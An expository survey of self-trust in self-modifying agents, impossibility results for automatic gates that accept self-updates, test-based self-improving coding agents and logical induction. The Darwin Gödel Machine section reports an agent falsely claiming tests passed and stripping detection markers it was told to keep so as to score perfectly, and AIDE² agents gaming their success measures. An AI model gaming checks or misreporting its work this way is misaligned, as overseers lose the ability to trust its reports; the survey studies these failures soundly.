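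### Trust without foresight

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose exact actions it can't foresee, by reasoning about the successor's general properties. They required this because an agent that could predict and check its successor's every action in advance would hardly need the successor. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who argued that people can't predict what a much more intelligent being would do.

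People do this when they hire an expert. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without predicting the grandmaster's moves. If they could predict all the moves, they would be just as good at chess. Similarly, the proof-based agents above know that their successors will act only on proofs, but not which proofs.

This is surprisingly hard to express with ordinary probability theory, which assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a reasoner can't know that its future self will choose well without knowing exactly what that self will choose. When they wrote in 2019, the results that respected the Vingean principle covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that look for an action good enough to pass some threshold.

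### Replacing proof with expected utility

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities, so agents that weigh up likely outcomes might avoid the obstacle. He didn't show that any such agent tiles, which Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set out to do in *Understanding Trust*. They say that an agent trusts a later agent, whether its own future self or another agent, if it wouldn't modify that agent given the chance. They hope that the theory will eventually also explain when people can justifiably trust an AI, and how to build an AI that is content to let people modify it.

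Their agents use updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $10. If it lands tails, they give you $100, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Under most decision theories, you should refuse once the coin has landed heads, because paying then gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average. An agent that refuses would therefore have wanted to rewrite itself before the toss, so its design doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

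To turn this into a theorem, Demski and colleagues describe an agent by its *policy*, a table that gives an action for every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which overwrite other entries in the table. For each policy π, they define an *effective policy*, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. If π has a robot rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has the robot only pretend to do so, and its table already contains the actions that the rewiring would have caused.

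They then assume that the world is fair, in the following sense:

**Policy fairness.** If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then the agent expects the same utility from π₁ and π₂.

In a fair world, only the agent's behaviour matters, not how it arrives at that behaviour. A world that punished agents for being written in a particular programming language would be unfair. Some assumption like this is necessary, because an unfair world could punish every agent that leaves itself unchanged.

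**Theorem 1.** In a fair world, an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility never strictly prefers one that involves self-modification.

*Proof.* Let π be any policy that involves self-modification. Its effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modifications to remove, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Since π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, the agent expects the same utility from both, by policy fairness. So every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart without self-modification.

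The theorem allows the agent to modify itself when it is indifferent. The fairness assumption also leaves out the most common reason for a rewrite, which is to think faster. It treats two policies that produce the same behaviour as equally good, even if one takes a thousand times as much computing power. So the theorem is about whether an agent preserves its design and has little to do with self-improvement. The assumption can also fail in more realistic settings, for example if other agents can read the agent's code and treat it differently because of what they find.

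Demski and colleagues also object that this version of UDT chooses the whole table in one enormous calculation, so the agent has no later decision to trust. No realistic agent could work out in advance what to do in every possible situation, and the result doesn't respect the Vingean principle.

### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's original version of UDT is more promising because it chooses a single action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices. But this can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and loses its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. Pressing green both times is best. But if the agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion, red has the higher expected value, so it presses red.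 If it reasons this way both times, it gets only $5.

An agent in this position would want to modify itself. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues add an assumption:

**Policy coordination.** If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then in each situation the agent considers that policy's action at least as good as its own.

Together with fairness, this implies a second theorem, that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did, its actual policy would contain that action. The effective version of the policy is equally good, so by the new assumption the agent would consider the corresponding harmless action at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference.

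Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this either, because the theorem relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent considers its own decisions good. This comes close to assuming the self-trust that the theorem was meant to explain.

They therefore prove a third theorem, which relies on the agent's knowledge of how it makes decisions. It applies only to self-modifications that change one later action and don't trigger any others. Suppose such a modification would force the agent to take action *b* later. The agent can reason like this:

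1. Making the modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then taking *b* anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions, one now and one later.
3. I can expect at least as much if I choose the best action now and my later action is *whichever one belongs to the best pair*, even though I don't know which one that is.
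4. The later action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best on its own.
5. My later self will choose whatever looks best on its own, because that is how I make decisions. So I lose nothing by leaving my later self alone.

This is much closer to what people mean by trusting someone's judgement. The agent knows only the rule it will use to choose later, and never works out what it will do.

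The weak point is step 3, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call "faith in joint argmax". It requires the agent's estimate of how well its best action will turn out to be at least as high as if it already knew the action, which is stronger than the natural expectation that the best action will turn out well. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent also has to estimate what it will itself estimate later, which leads back to problems of self-reference. They hope to handle these problems with logical inductors, reasoners that gradually improve their probabilities for mathematical statements, but their paper offers only conjectures about how.

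### Letting the agent learn to trust itself

A direct follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in step 3. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, any preference it has for a self-modification is also at most ε, because the other steps are exact and don't magnify the error.

In the follow-up, the agent reduces the error through experience. It makes the same kind of decision many times and considers hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended pair of actions and a predicted reward. It tests these predictions against the rewards it gets. In the long run, its average error and its average preference for self-modification both shrink to zero.

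Step 4 still needs a separate condition, roughly that the agent's choice now gives it no information about what it will choose elsewhere. The follow-up shows what can go wrong otherwise:

| | If the other choice is X | If the other choice is Y |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Action A is better in both columns. But suppose the agent believes that if it takes A, its other choice will be Y, and that if it takes B, its other choice will be X. It then expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it takes B.

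The agent does not need this condition if it commits to keep trying every pair of ordinary actions, in a smaller and smaller share of its decisions. It never has to try a self-modification, because the fairness assumption in step 1 makes each modification worth the same as a particular pair of ordinary actions, and the agent can learn that pair's value by taking those actions.

This is progress, because the agent now learns to trust itself through experience, much as Christiano suggested. But an average that shrinks to zero is weak protection against irreversible mistakes. The agent could still strongly prefer to modify itself on rare occasions, and a single bad modification might be irreversible. The agent can also try every pair of actions repeatedly only if none of them is fatal. And the follow-up still covers only modifications that change a single later action, made by an agent whose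 system of beliefs stays the same. How to trust a successor that forms its own beliefs, as a more intelligent one surely would, remains an open problem.

Demski has been working on another approach, in which instances of a UDT agent communicate with each other. According to his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, and Demski's first informal proof turned out to be wrong.

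*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that self-improving AI should rely on approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps, instead of exact guarantees. With a fixed limit there is a last agent, so the agents can't put off a task forever if it is due before the limit. But a rewrite that does well up to the limit may still do harm after it, so the agent needs some other reason to think it won't.

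## An automatic test that decides which self-updates to accept

Today, coding agents that rewrite themselves mostly rely on tests rather than proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask what such a test can guarantee. They treat agents as programs and use the term *gate* for any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed update. A gate could be a set of software tests, an automated code reviewer, or a reward model (a program trained to score an AI's outputs).

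### A candidate that does the opposite of the verdict

A gate V takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q. It always halts with an answer, 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Let J(p) be the true performance of p, which may be impossible to compute. We would like the gate to have two properties:

- *Soundness*, or no bad update accepted: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- *Completeness*, or no good update refused: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

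Each is trivial on its own. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

Moser and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that no gate has both properties, even for a very simple measure of performance. Let J(p) be 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and let J(p) be 0 otherwise. Suppose V is sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0 straight away, so J(p) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V on p and q's own text, and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

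- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. So J(q) = 0, and V has accepted an update that isn't an improvement.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. So J(q) = 1, and V has refused a genuine improvement.

Since V always halts, so does q, and one of the two cases must occur. The same proof works for any measure that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores better than another.

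Moser and colleagues say that the mathematics is old, and that for a fixed p the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, which they see as the formal counterpart of an AI that games its evaluator. The comparison is a little loose, since gaming a test means getting a bad update accepted and doesn't require performing well after a rejection. But both the proof and such an AI exploit the fact that a candidate can depend on the gate.

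### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

It might be enough for a gate to find one good update whenever there is one, without judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*, which receives p and the code of the program that generates proposals, and returns either one of the proposals or "none found". Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a searcher could skip every candidate that it can't analyse and still find a good one among the rest.

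Theorem 2 shows that this is impossible too. Consider a list whose first proposal, q, runs the searcher on that very list. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1. Every other proposal on the list is just p again. Whatever the searcher does is a mistake:

| The searcher returns | q outputs | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0 | It chose an update that isn't an improvement |
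| p | 1 | It chose an update that isn't an improvement |
| "None found" | 1 | It missed q, which is an improvement |

Theorem 1 also rules out a randomised gate that always halts and gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 for every p and q. This holds even though q can't do the opposite of a verdict that depends on coin tosses it hasn't seen. If such a gate existed, there would be only finitely many possible sequences of tosses, because the gate always halts. An ordinary program could go through them all, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts q, and accept q if that probability is at least 1/2. This program would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which contradicts Theorem 1.

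Hiding the gate's code doesn't restore the guarantee either, because the troublesome q still exists, even if it is harder to construct. Each decision to accept or reject also reveals something about how the gate works, so a system that proposes many updates can learn to predict the gate's decisions. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program, but people who review updates can also make both kinds of mistake.

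The remaining option is to give up one of the two properties. A gate that accepts an update only with a valid proof of improvement, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, is sound if its proof system is, but it misses infinitely many improvements. Under the simple measure above, proving that q is better than p means proving that q outputs 1 and that p never does. Running q is enough to prove the first part, but the second is a Π₁ claim, and no sound proof system can prove every true claim of this kind. Every improvement the gate misses therefore replaces a program that never outputs 1, though the system can't prove that it never will.

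### What a time limit restores

The theorems depend on programs being allowed to run for any length of time. Theorem 3 instead uses a bounded score J_T(p), which is 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. It states that if the number of proposals and the time for generating each one are also limited, there is a searcher that always halts, returns only proposals that improve the bounded score, and finds such a proposal whenever the permitted proposals include one.

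The searcher runs p for T steps, then generates the proposals one at a time, runs each for T steps, and returns the first that beats p. The limits can vary, as long as the searcher can calculate them before it starts. Moser and colleagues checked all three theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The self-referring candidate fails here because it runs out of time. If T is 1,000, the searcher runs q for 1,000 steps, so the whole search takes longer than that. But q has to run the entire search before it can do the opposite of the verdict, so it can't finish in 1,000 steps. Its bounded score is 0, and the searcher rejects it. No candidate can get around this by predicting the verdict faster, because the searcher is right about everything that happens within the limit.

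If we let q keep running, it eventually computes that the searcher didn't choose it and outputs 1, so it was an improvement after all. The searcher is complete for the bounded score, but not for true performance. The searcher also needs more computing time than it allows any candidate, which could be a serious problem if the agents are meant to work for months.

### Three improvements that halve performance

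Bounded tests can also go wrong without any self-reference. Moser and colleagues show how to construct sequences of updates in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers true performance. The example below applies their method to six tasks. "Fast" means a correct answer within the time limit, "slow" means a correct answer after it, and the scores count correct answers.

| Program | Answers to the six tasks | Bounded score | True performance |
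|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | slow, slow, slow, slow, slow, slow | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | fast, slow, slow, slow, slow, wrong | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | fast, fast, slow, slow, wrong, wrong | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | fast, fast, fast, wrong, wrong, wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate scores slow and wrong answers the same, so it registers only the gain. It accepts all three updates, which is the correct decision under the bounded score.

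Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the time limit. If users need an answer within a minute, slow answers are worthless and p₃ is the best program. If the limit is there only to make testing faster, the updates have destroyed half of the system's ability. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss here. But the longer test would miss the same kind of loss if the answers took longer than its limit. This is a particular concern for an AI that merges its goals, because the effects of a merger may not appear until long after any test has ended.

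### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the program around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
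2. It analyses the logs of the parent's tests and proposes a new feature, which the parent writes into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects only how likely the system is to build on it. In one run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a test that accepted only updates that raised the benchmark score would have rejected them and ended the line that led to the best agent.

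After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The original agent solved 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications instead, progress soon slowed. The gains also carried over to another test and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent solved 19% with the same new model.

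A smaller experiment shows how a system of this kind can raise its score without doing the task. The language model sometimes made up results instead of using its tools, such as reporting that software tests had passed when it had never run them. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to fix this. To measure success, they had the agent's code put special markers in the record of every real use of a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool.

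One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone. The test then had nothing to detect, but the model could still invent results. Another agent had made real progress on the problem but scored only 1.67, so any gate that compared the two scores would have selected the agent that cheated. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when the agents could read the checking code. But the agent with the perfect score couldn't read it, so hiding the code was only a partial defence.

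### Successors in 2026

Newer systems have higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for a system by Liu and colleagues, both on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems use different language models, so these scores are weak evidence about which method of self-improvement is best. Comparing what each system can and cannot change is more informative.

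The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to suggest new features. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. They first ran it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training robots. They then used the improved procedures to develop agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds these agents reached 63% accuracy, while the original procedure typically produced agents that scored zero. A score of zero can just mean that an agent gives its answers in the wrong format. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the final test questions secret doesn't stop agents from gaming the tasks they train on.

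Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, use something much closer to a gate. Their system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best agent so far on data the agents never see. In an eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. On a separate set of tasks, the agent gamed its measure of success in 32% of cases, down from 55%. This is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for honesty, but Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the drop.

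They also point out that their scores are noisy. A bad rewrite that gets lucky once becomes the starting point for everything that follows. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by giving the system a fixed budget for errors. Suppose we want at most a 5% chance that it *ever* accepts an update that isn't an improvement. We can allow the kth comparison an error probability of

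0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which is 2.5% for the first, about 0.8% for the second, and so on. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many comparisons there are. Without such a budget mistakes are common. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a system that accepted whatever did better in a quick trial made at least one mistake in 76.5% of runs.

Under this method, later updates need stronger and stronger evidence, and the system may never find another improvement that passes. The system also mustn't be able to rewrite the part that does the testing. The guarantee covers only the score that the test measures, so it wouldn't prevent the losses in the six-task example, where every update improves the bounded score.

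### Is self-certified improvement ill-posed?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a property an agent has only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a performance measure and a resource limit. He argues that no program can decide for every agent whether that agent has this property, and concludes that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it requires an AI to certify that it or its successor is generally intelligent.

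Even if the theorem holds, "ill-posed" is the wrong word. The halting problem has no general solution either, but it is a clear question. An AI deciding whether to rewrite itself needs an answer about only one successor, not all agents. It can show that the successor is better at a particular job without settling whether either of them is generally intelligent.

The argument for the theorem also has a gap. Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that never stop, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within fixed resource limits. Among programs that always stop within 1,000 steps, some output 1 on the input 0 and others don't, and we can detect this difference in behaviour by running them. Certifying an agent's performance on infinitely many tasks may still be impossible, but this needs a separate argument. Majumdar is more convincing when he insists that any claim of general ability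 should specify the tasks and resources it covers, as the guarantee in Theorem 3 does.

Moser and colleagues stress that a worst-case theorem doesn't show that self-improvement can't happen, or that nobody can build a useful gate for a restricted range of updates. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) shows how much a restriction can help. One example is a gate that judges updates by a measured feature whose average differs by one standard deviation between safe and unsafe updates. If the gate lets through only one in a million unsafe updates, it will accept at most about 87 in a million safe ones.

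Scrivens instead proposes a gate that accepts only small changes from a setting already known to be safe. A limit on how quickly the model's behaviour can change guarantees that the result is safe too, but this limit has to be estimated. The gate also has to reject any change that isn't small, even a good one. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of the safe updates and none of the unsafe ones.

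*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) recommends a different restriction. If self-modification can increase a model's complexity without limit, good results on test data no longer guarantee good results on new data. The proposed gate therefore accepts an update only if it clearly improves results on test data and keeps the model's complexity under a cap. Moser and colleagues suggest other restrictions, such as generating proposals without any information about the gate, or writing updates in a language so simple that a program can always determine their effects. They leave open which restrictions would restore which guarantees.

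## Reasoners that hold probabilities about their own beliefs

The diagonal constructions so far all take a definite answer, such as "halts", "provable" or "accept", and do the opposite. An answer of "50%" leaves much less to contradict.

### A theory that knows its own probabilities almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász gave a theory's language a symbol for the theory's own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language can't define its own truth. Logicians could already get around the theorem by leaving some sentences undefined, meaning neither true nor false. But then the language can't express which sentences are undefined, and many harmless sentences about the language itself are undefined too.

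Start with a theory T, such as ZFC, and add a symbol Pr, so that the language contains sentences like "Pr(φ) < 0.3", where φ may itself mention Pr. An assignment of probabilities to all the sentences is *coherent* if it spreads a total weight of 1 over the models of the language, which we can think of as possible worlds, and gives each sentence the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Coherence alone doesn't connect the symbol to the probabilities. A coherent assignment could give φ a probability of 1 and still be certain that Pr(φ) < 0.3. Christiano and his co-authors therefore also require the following:

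**Reflection principle.** For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

So if the system gives φ a probability of 0.62, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and also between 0.619 and 0.621.

Now use the diagonal lemma to get a sentence G that is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2".

1. Suppose Pr(G) is less than 1/2. By the reflection principle, the system is certain of this, so it is certain of G. Then Pr(G) is 1, a contradiction.
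2. Suppose Pr(G) is more than 1/2. The system is certain of this too, so it is certain that G is false. Then Pr(G) is 0, a contradiction.

So Pr(G) is exactly 1/2. We can work this out, but the system can't be certain of it. If it were, it would be certain that G is false, and Pr(G) would be 0. The system is certain that Pr(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2, but it gives probability 1/2 to Pr(G) being slightly below 1/2. In the models where Pr(G) is below 1/2, the difference is smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Such infinitely small numbers, like infinitely large ones, exist only in unintended models.

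This is also why the principle uses < and not ≤. With ≤, the system would have to be certain that 1/2 ≤ Pr(G) ≤ 1/2, and no coherent assignment could satisfy the principle.

### Why such probabilities exist

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem. The best known, Brouwer's, states that if the points of a disc or a cube are moved continuously within it, at least one point ends up where it started. For example, if you spread out a map of a city on a table in that city, one point on the map lies exactly above the place it represents. A more general theorem states that when each point is sent to a set of points, some point belongs to the set it is sent to.

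1. Treat each coherent assignment that is certain of T's axioms as a point in a space, with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The average of two such points is another one, and so is the limit of a sequence of them.
2. For each point A, let F(A) be the set of points that are right about A. A point B belongs to F(A) if B is certain of every statement "a < Pr(φ) < b" that is true when Pr stands for the probabilities in A.
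3. F(A) is never empty. Take any model of T and let Pr stand for the probabilities in A. An assignment that puts all its weight on this model belongs to F(A).
4. F has no sudden jumps. If A gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, so does every point close enough to A. (With ≤, this step would fail.)
5. So some point A belongs to F(A). It is right about itself, which is what the reflection principle requires.

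The proof gives no method for finding A, and there can't be one. If a program could approximate all the probabilities as closely as we like, we could use it to go through the sentences one by one and add either the sentence or its negation to T, keeping the joint probability of the added sentences above zero. The two options split the current joint probability between them, so at least one has at least half of it, and the program can find one that has at least a third. The result would be a complete and consistent theory whose theorems a program could list, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

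### Certainty about a button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares report that the system also suffers from the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. Fallenstein worked out this result in 2014.

The argument about agents that consult an idealised oracle also works if they consult this system instead. If the system gave a probability below 1 that a later agent will press the button, the reflection principle would make it certain that it gave such a probability, and so certain that the agent who has to act on that probability presses. As before, the system is therefore certain at every step that someone will press later, so agents that press only when they have to will all wait.

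The system is therefore certain of something false, although it satisfies the reflection principle. As with the sentence G, the cause is that the system can't be certain that a probability is exactly 1, only that it is above every number below 1. It is certain that some agent will find a probability below 1 and press the button, but no agent does. Accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities don't guarantee accurate beliefs about what will happen.

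### Beliefs as market prices

A coherent assignment of probabilities also requires an unrealistic amount of knowledge. Suppose φ is the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and φ is true. Then φ follows from 1 + 1 = 2, like every other mathematical truth. A sentence can't be less probable than something it follows from, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even though someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give φ a probability of about 10%.

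*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces perfect coherence with a standard that a computer can meet. It treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner announces a price for every sentence and must buy and sell at those prices. If a share of φ costs 30 cents on day n, the reasoner's probability for φ that day, written Prₙ(φ), is 30%.

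Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have found every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and their computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial in n.

We judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every world that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the proof arrived it would make 50 cents on every share. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. If someone then proves "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining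 world.

**Logical induction criterion.** No efficient trader exploits the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a reasoner that meets this criterion a *logical inductor*. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Taken literally, the standard of never accepting such bets is impossible to meet, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner does can always find some. The criterion for a logical inductor is weaker, since its prices only have to withstand bookmakers with limited computing time.

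This is enough to make the prices behave like sensible beliefs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes an extremely long time, and PA can't prove that it does this for every input. PA can still prove it for each particular input, by running the program. If the price of "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" kept dropping below 95 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. The price on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even though PA can't prove the general pattern and the proof for input n may arrive millions of days later.

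Similar arguments show that each price eventually settles, since a trader could otherwise keep buying low and selling high. They also show that the final prices are coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it, and proved that ten more follow.

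### How to set prices that nobody can beat

The prices depend on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the prices. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. That trader would make money at any price.

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. For instance, a trader might buy 10 × (0.5 − p) shares of this sentence at a price of p dollars. It buys fewer shares as the price rises toward 50 cents, doesn't trade at exactly 50 cents, and sells above that.

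In general, we can adjust each price by adding the number of shares the trader wants to buy, or subtracting the number it wants to sell, and cutting off the result at $0 and $1. Because the orders depend continuously on the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some set of prices doesn't change under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it can't make a profit in any possible world.

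The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single fund, capping each trader's losses and giving later traders on the list smaller and smaller stakes. It then tries out prices until it finds some at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. These gains add up to less than $1 over all time, so the fund can't exploit the market. No efficient trader can either, because the fund holds a fixed share of each trader's gains and the other traders' losses are limited, so if any trader could exploit the market, the fund could too.

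The 2013 proof also relied on a fixed point, but it had to be exact and cover infinitely many sentences. The market involves only finitely many sentences each day, and an approximate fixed point is enough, so a program can find one.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

PA can express statements about what any program computes, including the program that sets the prices, so traders can bet on the prices themselves. The result is an approximate version of the reflection principle. Take any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, and two bounds a and b. (The bounds may also vary from day to day.)

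**Introspection.** If Prₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval from a to b by more than a small margin, the inductor is nearly certain on day n that this probability is inside. If Prₙ(φₙ) is outside by more than the margin, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not inside. The margin and the remaining doubt shrink to zero as n grows.

The theorem gives no guarantee for probabilities close to the bounds, so it can hold even for self-referential sentences. For any fraction p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Prₙ(χₙ) < p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Prₙ(χₙ) approaches p as n grows.

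They compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you think this claim is: "Your confidence in this claim will be below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." Becoming sure that the claim is true puts your confidence above 80% and makes the claim false, while becoming sure that it is false puts your confidence below 80% and makes it true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

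An inductor does the same. According to MIRI, when p = 1/2, its probabilities get extremely close to 50% and vary so irregularly that no polynomial-time method can predict whether the next one will be above or below. Each sentence still has a definite truth value, which anyone with enough computing time can find by working out the inductor's probability on day n and checking which side of 50% it was on.

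An AI trying to merge two goals could usually manage with approximate knowledge of its own probabilities. If it gives one plan a 70% chance of satisfying both goals and another 40%, it doesn't need to know these figures exactly to choose between them. An error would matter only if a decision depended on whether a probability was just above or just below some threshold.

### Confidence in every bounded claim

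A logical inductor also comes to trust the theory behind its theorem prover. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, an inductor that uses PA becomes nearly certain, by day n, that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. As we saw, PA's proofs of such statements can be enormous, but the inductor doesn't have to wait for them because it learns from the shorter cases.

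This isn't impressive on its own. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would do equally well. But that program would treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until the contradiction turned up. If an efficient program writes out one inconsistent theory after another, a logical inductor learns to assign a low probability to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to find by then. It can also learn to assign a high probability to stronger theories, such as ZFC, being free of contradictions in proofs of any bounded length.

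By contrast, PA can neither prove nor refute the general statement "PA is consistent", assuming that everything PA proves is true. A logical inductor's probability for such a sentence never approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence approached zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. Because PA never refutes the sentence, there is always a world consistent with what has been proved so far in which every share pays $1, so the trader would exploit the market. A trader who sells shares can prevent the price from approaching $1 in the same way.

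An inductor is nearly certain of each case but permanently unsure of the general statement, just as PA proves each case but not the general statement. Garrabrant and colleagues joke that an inductor responds to the general question much as a human philosopher would, by musing about infinitely large numbers.

This also limits what an inductor can conclude about safety. Suppose a program will never send a particular command, but PA can't prove this. For any computable f, the inductor learns to expect no such command within f(n) steps, but it never becomes certain that the program will never send one.

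MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a theorem by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that shows a drawback of becoming certain of general claims after seeing enough examples. If a computable reasoner converges on believing every true Π₁ sentence (a claim of the form "this never happens"), and its beliefs fit together in some plausible ways, it will disbelieve some true Π₂ sentences, a more complex class that includes Goodstein's theorem.

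An inductor can, however, assume that PA is consistent. If we replace all its probabilities with probabilities given that PA is consistent, we get a logical inductor for PA plus that axiom. This resembles a step up Turing's ladder, because the new inductor is unsure whether the larger theory is consistent.

### Trust in later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove two main results about an inductor's opinion of its future beliefs. The first is that today's probability approaches the average of the probabilities that the inductor expects to have later. It doesn't think, for example, that φ is unlikely but that tomorrow it will learn that φ is likely. The second result is that it expects later changes of mind to be for good reasons:

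**Self-trust.** Given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, the inductor now considers φ at least about p likely.
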